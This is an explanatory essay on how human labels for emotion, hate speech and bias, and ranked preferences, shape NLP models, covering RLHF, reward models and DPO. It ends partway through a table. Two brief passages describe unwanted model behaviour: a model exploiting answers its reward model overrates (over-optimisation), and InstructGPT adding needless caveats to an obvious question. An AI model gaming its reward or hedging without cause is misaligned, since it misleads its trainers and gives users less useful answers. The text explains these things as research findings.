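Bagdon and colleagues collected all three kinds of label for the same posts. They asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland to recall an event that had made them feel a given emotion and that they had posted about with a picture. The participants labelled what they had felt and what they had expressed in the post. Three readers then tried to infer those labels for each of 1,440 posts.

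The main emotion the writer felt and the main one they expressed differed in only about 10% of posts. The gap between writers and readers was larger. Readers' labels matched the writer's expressed emotion with an F1 of 0.47, while two readers of the same post matched each other at 0.57. Taking a majority vote of the three readers raised the match with the writer only to 0.48. Readers often misread a post in the same way, so adding more of them mostly gives a more reliable measure of what readers think the writer expressed.

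Missing context accounts for much of the gap. Readers also described the event they thought had prompted each post. Their F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where their description was least like the author's, and 0.61 in the quarter where it was most similar. A small model trained on the posts scored 0.51, and one trained on the authors' descriptions of the events scored 0.60. These descriptions were probably more explicit than an ordinary post, but the result suggests that posts leave out some of the information readers need.

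A model trained on outsiders' labels learns to predict those labels, even where outsiders misread the writer. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each label occurs for texts of that kind. If 90 of 100 labellers call "fine, go without me" annoyed, the model learns to give annoyance a probability of about 0.9, even if only 40 of 100 people who send such a message are annoyed. If the developers keep only the majority label, the model learns a probability close to 1. Testing it on more labels from outsiders won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same misreading. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found a similar gap in recorded speech. Models trained on observers' labels did worse at predicting speakers' own reports of their emotions, though they did better when the subject seemed to matter personally to the speaker.

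Training on writers' labels solves only part of this. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) trained a model on millions of messages from Vent, a social network where writers tag each message with an emotion. The model predicted writers' tags better than human readers did, with an F1 of 0.18 against 0.15 across 88 emotions. But it matched the readers' labels more closely, at 0.25, though it had never trained on them. This is probably because writers' individual choices average out over millions of messages, so the model learns the words' ordinary associations, which readers also rely on. A model trained this way can learn how often people who write "fine, go without me" are hurt, but it can't tell whether a particular sender is hurt unless it also sees the earlier messages.

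### More languages and newer models

Later projects have been more explicit about what their labels measure. For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and defined the label as the emotion most people would think the speaker might have felt. Outside readers are the right people to ask for this label because it measures perceived emotion. Labellers rated six emotions from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two labellers marked it and the average rating was above 0.5.

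Under this rule, the same faint emotion could count in one language and not in another, because the number of labellers varied. Yoruba texts had three labellers and Hausa texts had five. If two labellers saw mild anger and the rest saw none, a Yoruba text would average 0.67 and count as angry, while a Hausa text would average 0.4 and not count. The team also published every labeller's ratings, so other researchers can apply a different rule or train models on the disagreements between labellers.

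More than 200 teams submitted systems to a competition based largely on these texts. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports best F1 scores of 0.926 for Hindi, 0.823 for English and 0.325 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. These scores partly reflect how hard the texts were. Labellers had written most of the Hindi sentences specifically to convey emotion, and most carried a single label, which makes them easier to classify. The Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, so the scores for those two languages are easier to compare. The best score for Mozambican Portuguese was 0.548, so the texts themselves were hard, and the systems' weaker command of Emakhuwa probably accounts for much of the remaining drop. Borisov (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, tried to make up for the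 shortage of labelled text by generating over a million examples in 23 languages, not including Emakhuwa.

Two newer models matched people's own reports of negative emotions better than human observers did, but their results on positive emotions were mixed. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, labelled by the people who had lived through them, and had five observers read each of 500 of these accounts. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.64 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, against 0.56 for the observers. On positive emotions, the observers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49. These scores are averages over stories. When the researchers averaged over emotions instead, both models scored slightly higher than the observers on positive emotions too. The models tended to miss hope and gratitude.

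These scores are higher than those of Li and colleagues, partly because the texts were fuller. A chatbot interviewed each participant and assembled the answers into a story. The stories averaged 95 tokens and included much of the context that an ordinary post leaves out. The chatbot's involvement may also have made them easier for a language model to read.

A model can also match the usual label without predicting when people would disagree. Sun and colleagues sampled repeated ratings from four smaller models and found that the ratings gave little indication of which aspects of an event human observers would judge differently. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that they captured the labels people gave but not the uncertainty in them.

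### When expertise helps

If ordinary readers misjudge emotion, trained readers might do better, but few studies directly compare psychologists and crowd workers on emotion labels. The closest evidence comes from a related task, judging how much empathy a reply shows. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from three experts with those of crowd workers and language models. The experts answered 21 questions about replies in 200 conversations.

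The experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Agreement with the experts was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The crowd workers for one set of conversations fell short of the experts even after an hour's training. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowd workers each read it differently, and one thought it validated the person's emotions.

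The experts' advantage depended on the question. They agreed closely on whether a reply gave practical advice or asked about the person's experience, both of which are visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (median kappa 0.29).

The people receiving support had also rated the replies themselves on six questions, and their ratings agreed more with those of crowd workers (a median of 0.33) than with those of experts (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that this is because recipients and crowd workers both rated generously. Even so, expertise seems to make labels more consistent with a professional definition, which is useful when the label has one, but this doesn't show that experts know better how someone felt.

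The word "expert" can also mean very little. The three expert labellers in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) were native English speakers working as research assistants in language technology or nearby fields. Their labels differed substantially despite their similar backgrounds. A follow-up, *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), shows that some of the difference was in how many passages they labelled. Two of them gave an emotion for 1,593 and 1,369 passages, and the third for only 184. The form had a separate option for passages with no emotion, so a blank did not record that judgement. Computing kappa with blanks counted as "no" would therefore partly measure how thoroughly each person filled in the form.

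Some disagreement is error that better checking can remove. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to flag and replace implausible labels, and small classifiers performed better on the corrected data.

Muhammad and colleagues used crowdsourcing platforms to find labellers for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, but recruited fluent speakers directly for many other languages because the platforms had too few. People who are fluent in the same language may not share a culture. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues warn that the GoEmotions labels may not apply to English speakers elsewhere, because all the labellers were in India. Demszky and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion in largely the same way.

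When a product depends on what the writer felt, asking the writer may be a better use of money than hiring more qualified strangers. Sun and colleagues paid £4.20, including platform fees, for each participant's story and labels, and £1.68 for each observer's reading of it.

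## Labelling bias and hate speech

A label for emotion can be wrong because the writer did feel something, even if nobody else can find out what, but there may be no such fact to make a label for hate speech or bias right or wrong. Two labellers who read "He's very well-spoken for someone from that housing estate" might agree that the speaker meant it kindly, that it assumes people on the estate speak badly, and that some residents would feel insulted. One could still call it prejudiced and the other merely tactless, because they disagree about what counts as prejudice. Learning more about the speaker won't settle that. Either each labeller decides what counts, or somebody writes a definition for all of them to use.

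### Asking for an opinion or applying a standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named these two designs in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In *descriptive* labelling, each person gives their own view, as in an opinion survey. In *prescriptive* labelling, everyone applies one written standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a program to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

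How to interpret a disagreement depends on the design. If two people apply the same guidelines and give different labels, either somebody made a mistake or the guidelines don't cover the case, and the company can fix both. When people give their own views instead, they may really disagree or one of them may have made a mistake, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Many datasets follow neither design consistently. In one widely used collection of tweets, labellers received a brief definition of hate speech that depended partly on the author's intent, which they had to guess.

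Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from that collection and had 60 crowd workers in the UK label each one as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
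| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Under the short definition, a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. Labellers given this definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their personal opinions, and the disagreements within each group tended to be about the same posts. People with only a definition probably fell back on their own views. The original labellers had split two to one on all 200 tweets, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of posts.

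A kappa of 0.78 shows that the labellers applied a standard, but not that the standard is right. If guidelines told labellers to mark every post containing a listed slur as hateful, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would also mark posts that quote a slur to report it. Written guidelines let outsiders read the standard and object to it, but they never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, according to a 2021 leak, and labellers still have to use their own judgement in cases that such guidelines don't cover.

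### Dialect and toxicity labels

That judgement can go wrong when labellers don't know how a community uses its words. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two large collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, including the one Röttger and colleagues later used. They used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35).

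Some of the correlation may come from how researchers gathered the tweets. The first collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive". Such a search also finds harmless tweets by people who use some of those terms casually among friends.

Classifiers trained on these labels inherited the pattern. Among tweets that the labellers had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English typical of white users. Presumably it had learned to treat features of the dialect as signs of offence. On tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey, it predicted "offensive" 1.5 times as often for Black authors as for white ones. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection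 Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found evidence of racial bias in all of them.

Commercial tools had the same problem. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's parent company Alphabet, scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at less than 10%. Speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. New workers judged 1,351 tweets. One group saw each tweet's likely dialect, another was prompted to consider the author's likely race, and a control group saw only the text. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. When workers were asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the average score was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both of the others. When they were asked whether it offended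 them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25. Some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. Still, the labels depended partly on who the workers thought was speaking, and a classifier that receives only the text lacks that information.

### Labellers' identities and beliefs

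*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that labellers' race predicted their ratings less than the researchers expected, so hiring more Black labellers may reduce bias less than it seems. In the study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Black and white participants did not differ reliably in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Black participants rated posts with anti-Black content slightly more offensive, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.59 for white participants.

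Beliefs made a larger difference. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more politically conservative participants (−0.44). In a second study, 173 people labelled 571 posts under conditions closer to an ordinary labelling project. The link with racist beliefs was weaker but in the same direction, and conservative labellers rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal labellers did.

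Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such effects in four English datasets on harmful language. Their statistical model allows for differences in how harsh labellers are and how bad the texts are. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait such as age, gender or politics predicted ratings on its own, but combinations of traits sometimes did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

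Labellers' traits also mattered for particular kinds of text. In a third dataset, women seemed to rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. Maurer and colleagues conclude that many women should label such comments, and that a majority vote shouldn't erase their answers. But when they split that dataset's labellers randomly into two halves and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so any single pattern could be due to who happened to take part. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) is similarly cautious about 44,813 hate speech ratings, treating the differences between white labellers and labellers of colour as differences in which cues go with higher ratings, rather than as fixed properties of either group.

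### Lived experience and expertise

Members of the same targeted group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), Black, LGBTQIA+ and female labellers judged posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Telling labellers to assume that the author belonged to the community hardly improved agreement on whether to report a post. Alpha was 0.18, against 0.15 when they assumed that the author was an outsider. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, and they received no training. A larger group might agree more or less, but these results are evidence against treating one or two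 members as representative of their whole community.

Experience has nevertheless changed labels in several studies. Chance and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Zeerak Talat in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had received training. The experts were activists, including feminists, so they knew the subject well but also had a position on it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes the opposite pattern in a cyberbullying study, where outside labellers missed implicit bullying that the people who wrote the posts had marked. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 papers on disagreement between labellers, mentions a project where community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics.

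Someone who knows how a community talks can recognise a harmless use of an alarming word or a threat made in ordinary words. This knowledge can correct mistakes about what a text means, but it isn't enough to determine how offensive a joke has to be before a website should remove it.

### Political and media slant

Slant in the news is also difficult to label because labellers may judge it against different ideas of a neutral account. Suppose a newspaper reports, "The minister finally admitted that the scheme had failed." The word "admitted" implies that the scheme did fail, and "finally" implies that the minister should have said so sooner. A labeller who already thinks the scheme failed may see plain reporting, while one who thinks it worked may see an attack.

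Guidelines can require labellers to flag verbs that take a disputed claim for granted. Slant by omission is harder to cover because the guidelines would have to list the facts a fair report should include, and the two sides often disagree about which facts those are.

Researchers have studied labellers' effect on slant labels less than their effect on hate speech labels. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Luo, Card and Jurafsky of media coverage of global warming, in which stance labels varied with labellers' backgrounds. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in TikTok comments, relied on six labellers living in Germany and notes that their political leanings may have affected how they read anti-immigrant content. The labellers first decided whether a comment referred to immigrants and then whether it portrayed them negatively. This split probably confines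 most of the political disagreement to the second question.

Labellers also disagree about whether posts on political subjects are offensive. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. All five labellers agreed on only 42% of them.

### Training on disagreement

Suppose five labellers, A to E, read the sentence about the minister. A, B and C call it biased, and D and E do not. A developer can turn these five answers into a training target in at least four ways.

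| Method | Target for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Label proportions | 0.6 |
| A separate prediction per labeller | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Clusters of labellers | 1, 1, 0 (if the clusters are A and B, C alone, and D and E) |

With *majority vote*, the model trains on a single answer, and a vote of three to two looks the same as a unanimous one. With *label proportions*, it trains on the share of labellers who said "biased". Both can use the same loss. If *q* is the target and *p* is the model's probability for "biased", it is

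$$L = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

When *q* is 1, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training rewards certainty. When *q* is 0.6, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 at *p* = 0.6 and rises to 1.85 at *p* = 0.99.

According to Bhandari, Perspective API was trained on the proportion of labellers who found a text toxic. If three out of ten did, the target was 0.3. The model's score therefore estimates the share of people who would object to a text, not how strongly they would object.

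Five labellers give only a rough estimate of the proportion of readers who would call a sentence biased. If the true proportion is 40%, a majority of five randomly chosen readers would still call it biased about 32% of the time. Majority vote would then label the sentence biased without recording any disagreement. The proportion of labellers who called it biased is just as subject to chance, but it shows how close the vote was.

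A model that makes *a separate prediction per labeller* keeps track of who disagreed, which proportions don't record. Usually one shared network processes the text, and a small output layer for each person then predicts that person's label. For each text, training adds up the losses for only the people who labelled it. The model can learn that D rarely objects to loaded verbs, but only if it has enough of D's labels. In GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, the number of comments each person labelled ranged from 3 to 4,800. Newer models represent each labeller by a list of learned numbers instead of a separate layer. Xu and Jurgens report that this works better when there are thousands of labellers who each gave few labels.

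Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, clustered labellers who tended to agree, using Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between each pair on the texts both had labelled. They then trained a model to predict each cluster's label. For hate speech in 13 languages, the best version of this method had an average F1 of 73.9, against 61.2 for a model trained on majority votes.

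The figures overstate what clustering achieved. Seven of the 13 languages had no more labellers than labels per text, so each "cluster" was one person. One of these was isiZulu, where the majority-vote model scored 21.0 although all three labellers had agreed on 81% of the texts. That low score looks more like the result of a failed training run than of losing minority opinions. In the six languages where labellers were grouped, scores averaged 72.1 for clusters, 71.5 for the same type of model with a separate prediction for each labeller, and 64.3 for majority vote. Clustering therefore did about as well as modelling each person, with fewer outputs to train.

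Belay and colleagues also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against majority-vote labels. Their experiment shows that individual answers can help a model predict the majority label, but it doesn't test whether the model represents the minority accurately.

### Keeping disagreement and still deciding

Majority voting does the most harm when the outvoted people know something the others don't. If only one labeller in five recognises a coded insult to her own community, the majority label will be "harmless". As with misread emotions, collecting more labels from the same mix of people will not help. Recording the share of labellers who chose each label would preserve her objection as 0.2, and training a model to predict each labeller's answer separately would preserve it in full.

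Disagreement between labellers is not always worth preserving, because some of it reflects carelessness or indecision rather than differences between people. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They warn that a model which predicts labels from demographic groups can reproduce stereotypes and hide variation within each group. Collecting demographic information about labellers can also put their privacy at risk.

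Even a moderation system trained on proportions has to leave a post up or take it down. If the model predicts 0.6 for a post, a site that removes posts above 0.5 will delete it, and a site with a cut-off of 0.7 will keep it. Training on proportions therefore only postpones the choice of a standard until someone sets the cut-off. For this reason, Bhandari recommends prescriptive labels for moderation. He argues that labellers with a precise rulebook don't need to share the background of the people a post targets. However, a rulebook can also repeat its writer's blind spots.

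Surveys of the problem by Röttger and colleagues and by Xu and Jurgens both discuss *jury learning*, a 2022 method in which the operator specifies the make-up of a jury and the model predicts how each member would vote. Somebody still has to pick the jury, but other people can see and challenge that choice. A site can also send a post to a human moderator when the model predicts disagreement about it.

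A chat assistant can give a fuller answer than a moderation system. If a user asks whether the sentence about the minister is biased, the assistant can explain what "admitted" implies and why readers might disagree. But its training may not encourage such answers, because a reward model has to combine labellers' conflicting preferences into one score.

### Toxicity and bias in InstructGPT

InstructGPT was an early test of whether general training on human demonstrations and comparisons would make a model's own writing less toxic or biased. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT and GPT-3 the openings of texts, many of them toxic, and measured the toxicity of what each model wrote next. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. Training had mainly made the model better at following instructions,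 so when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on bias. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two versions. They scored each pair by its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is divided, and counted lower entropy as more bias. An even split scores 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47 bits. When InstructGPT was instructed to be respectful, it scored as more biased. But under this measure any strong preference counts as bias, even a preference for the version that contradicts a stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed model might have been more certain in general.

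The toxicity scores came from Perspective API. Labellers' ratings, collected as a check, showed the same pattern, which makes the result more credible. Chance and colleagues later found that the API's scores matched community members' judgements of reclaimed slurs poorly. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the judgements people made when they assumed an outsider was writing.

Muscato and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues that found language models reflect a predominantly left-leaning perspective. In their own experiments, they asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to consider several points of view before labelling hate speech, offensive language and abuse. This improved the models' predictions of the majority label, but they still did poorly at reproducing the differences between individual labellers' answers.

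## Learning what users expect from ranked answers

A model can't learn to improve an email from labels for emotion or bias. A labeller can write one good answer as an example, but it is often quicker to have the model write several answers and the labeller rank them.

### Judging an answer and writing one

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates that a labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 4 to write a summary, but only 1.5 to choose the better of two summaries. Labellers usually read a passage once and made three comparisons, so each comparison took about 2.3 minutes including reading time, against 6.5 for a demonstration. Comparing is also faster than scoring an answer against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes and rubric scoring took 4.73, yet comparisons were better at separating stronger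 work from weaker.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a written summary can carry thousands. Even so, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports an advantage for reinforcement learning on comparisons, which was clearer when the researchers counted labellers' time.

This is probably because a comparison contains information that a demonstration doesn't. Suppose a model drafts two versions of the tenant's email about the boiler. One is polite but leaves out the earlier reports of the fault, and the other includes them but threatens to sue. A labeller who prefers the second draft shows that the omission is worse than the threat. A good demonstration would contain neither mistake, so the model couldn't learn from it which is worse. Comparisons can also correct bad habits that nobody would think to address in a demonstration.

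### From a ranking to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgements into a score that a program can compute. Ouyang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. They had models answer each of about 33,000 prompts several times. The answers differed because a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt.

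A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The pairs are not independent, because a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Four answers have only 24 possible orders, so ranking them conveys at most 4.6 bits, not 6. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgements, their model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

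That model was the *reward model*, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of a next token. Given a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it produces a score *r*(*x*, *y*). A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. If *y*₁ is the answer the labeller preferred and *y*₂ the other one, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

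$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}, \qquad L = -\log P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

Suppose the preferred draft scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a preference probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the labeller had preferred the lower-scoring draft, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores more than twice as hard. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

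### Training against the score

The next stage needs no labellers. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts for this stage.

The reward model is only an approximation of what labellers like, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that it overrates. This is over-optimisation, and the usual precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average of

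$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the whole answer, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the draft that scored 1.2 has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces the draft's score to 0.9.

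Further training cannot improve the objective once this quantity is the same for every answer. At that point, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The larger β is, the less the scores move the model away from its starting probabilities.

Despite the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage of training recovered most of the lost performance, and worked better than increasing the penalty. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed for GPT-3's pretraining.

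### Leaving out the reward model

RLHF is complicated to run, because it involves several models and has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. They turned the result above around. If the scores determine the best model's probabilities, then those probabilities also reveal the scores:

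$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives the loss for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

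As before, the function σ converts a difference into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and makes larger changes for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.8 in score requires the preferred answer to become about 3,000 times as likely relative to the other answer. Spread over 100 tokens, that is a change of only about 8% per token.

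DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which may not include the mistakes the model makes later in training.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the two-stage method had nevertheless produced the strongest results, even though passing comparisons through a reward model can only lose information. They found most support for the explanation that judging is often simpler than generating for models too. A reward model is then easier to learn from the same data, and reinforcement learning can limit its search to models that score well under that simple reward model.

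### InstructGPT's results

In 2022, labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had this training, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented details in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

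Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so no reward model could have predicted every choice. Even one that always picked the more popular answer would have been right only 73% to 84% of the time. The figure would be 73% if labellers split evenly on some pairs and agreed completely on the rest, and 84% if the majority was the same size on every pair.

To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained the model on four groups' choices and tested it on the fifth's. It predicted the choices of labellers it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the others with 69.6%. This small drop suggests that the model learned mostly shared preferences, though everyone in the test worked from the same guidelines. A separate group, hired without the screening test, preferred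 InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers.

Some of the shared preferences came from the labellers' guidelines. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors such as the ball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to favour caveats even where the answer was obvious.

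### Comparisons in current training

Preference training is now one stage among several. Olmo 3, a family of open models, has separate published versions from before and after DPO. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested both versions at 7 billion parameters in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. The model scored 34.3 before DPO and 50.4 after on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. It scored 80.2 both times on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. In this case at least, preference training mainly improved qualities that a program can't check. Developers also use language models instead of people to choose the better answer in the pairs used at this stage.

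Comparisons also help people choose between finished models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website run by the French government where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick one. Their votes feed a French-language leaderboard. The government also publishes the votes for use in training, because most preference data is in English.

### Whose expectations the model learns

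When a user types "make this better", a labeller ranks the drafts instead of the user, so the reward model learns from the labeller's guess at what the user wanted. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Ouyang and colleagues list several other groups whose wishes shaped the result. The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and their interests could differ from those of the people using their products. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps users on its site as long as possible. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. To save money, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows where others would have disagreed.

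### When preferences split 60 to 40

Suppose a user asks whether to repaint a flat before selling it, and 60% of labellers prefer a plain "Yes" while 40% prefer a list of things the decision depends on. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses a similar split between direct answers and caveats to argue that training on pooled preferences fails the minority.

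Like a classifier trained on label proportions, the reward model does best by predicting the 60% share, which gives "Yes" a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A unanimous choice would produce a much larger lead, so the scores reflect the division of opinion. But the lead would be the same if every labeller were undecided and picked "Yes" six times out of ten, so the scores don't show how opinion was divided.

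Reinforcement learning then removes most of this division from the model's answers. Without a drift penalty, the model earns the highest average score by answering "Yes" every time, however small the lead. With the penalty, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, the trained model's odds of giving the majority's answer are the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the starting model's odds, where β is the penalty's weight. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. If the labellers' odds are 1.5 to 1, the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it says "Yes" about 98% of the time.

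The starting model also affects which answers the trained model gives. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the starting model never gives a particular answer, the penalty for departing from that model keeps the trained model from giving it, even if most labellers would prefer it. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

Slocum and colleagues address this by dividing the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that keeps its answers varied. The right setting would in theory reproduce the 60 to 40 split, but the quality of the answers suffered when the researchers pushed variety that far, and a middle setting worked best. This may be partly because some disagreement is noise. In the dataset the researchers used, labellers disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and favouring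 the majority's answer filters out some careless choices.

Pooling can also work against the majority. For example, there could be a third answer, "Yes, unless the walls are already in good condition". The 60% would still rank the plain "Yes" first, the new answer second and the list last. The 40% would rank the new answer first, the list second and the plain "Yes" last.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to the first alternative | Share who prefer it to the second alternative | Average |
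|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "Yes" | 60% (over "Yes, unless") | 60% (over the list) | 60% |
| "Yes, unless" | 40% (over plain "Yes") | 100% (over the list) | 70% |
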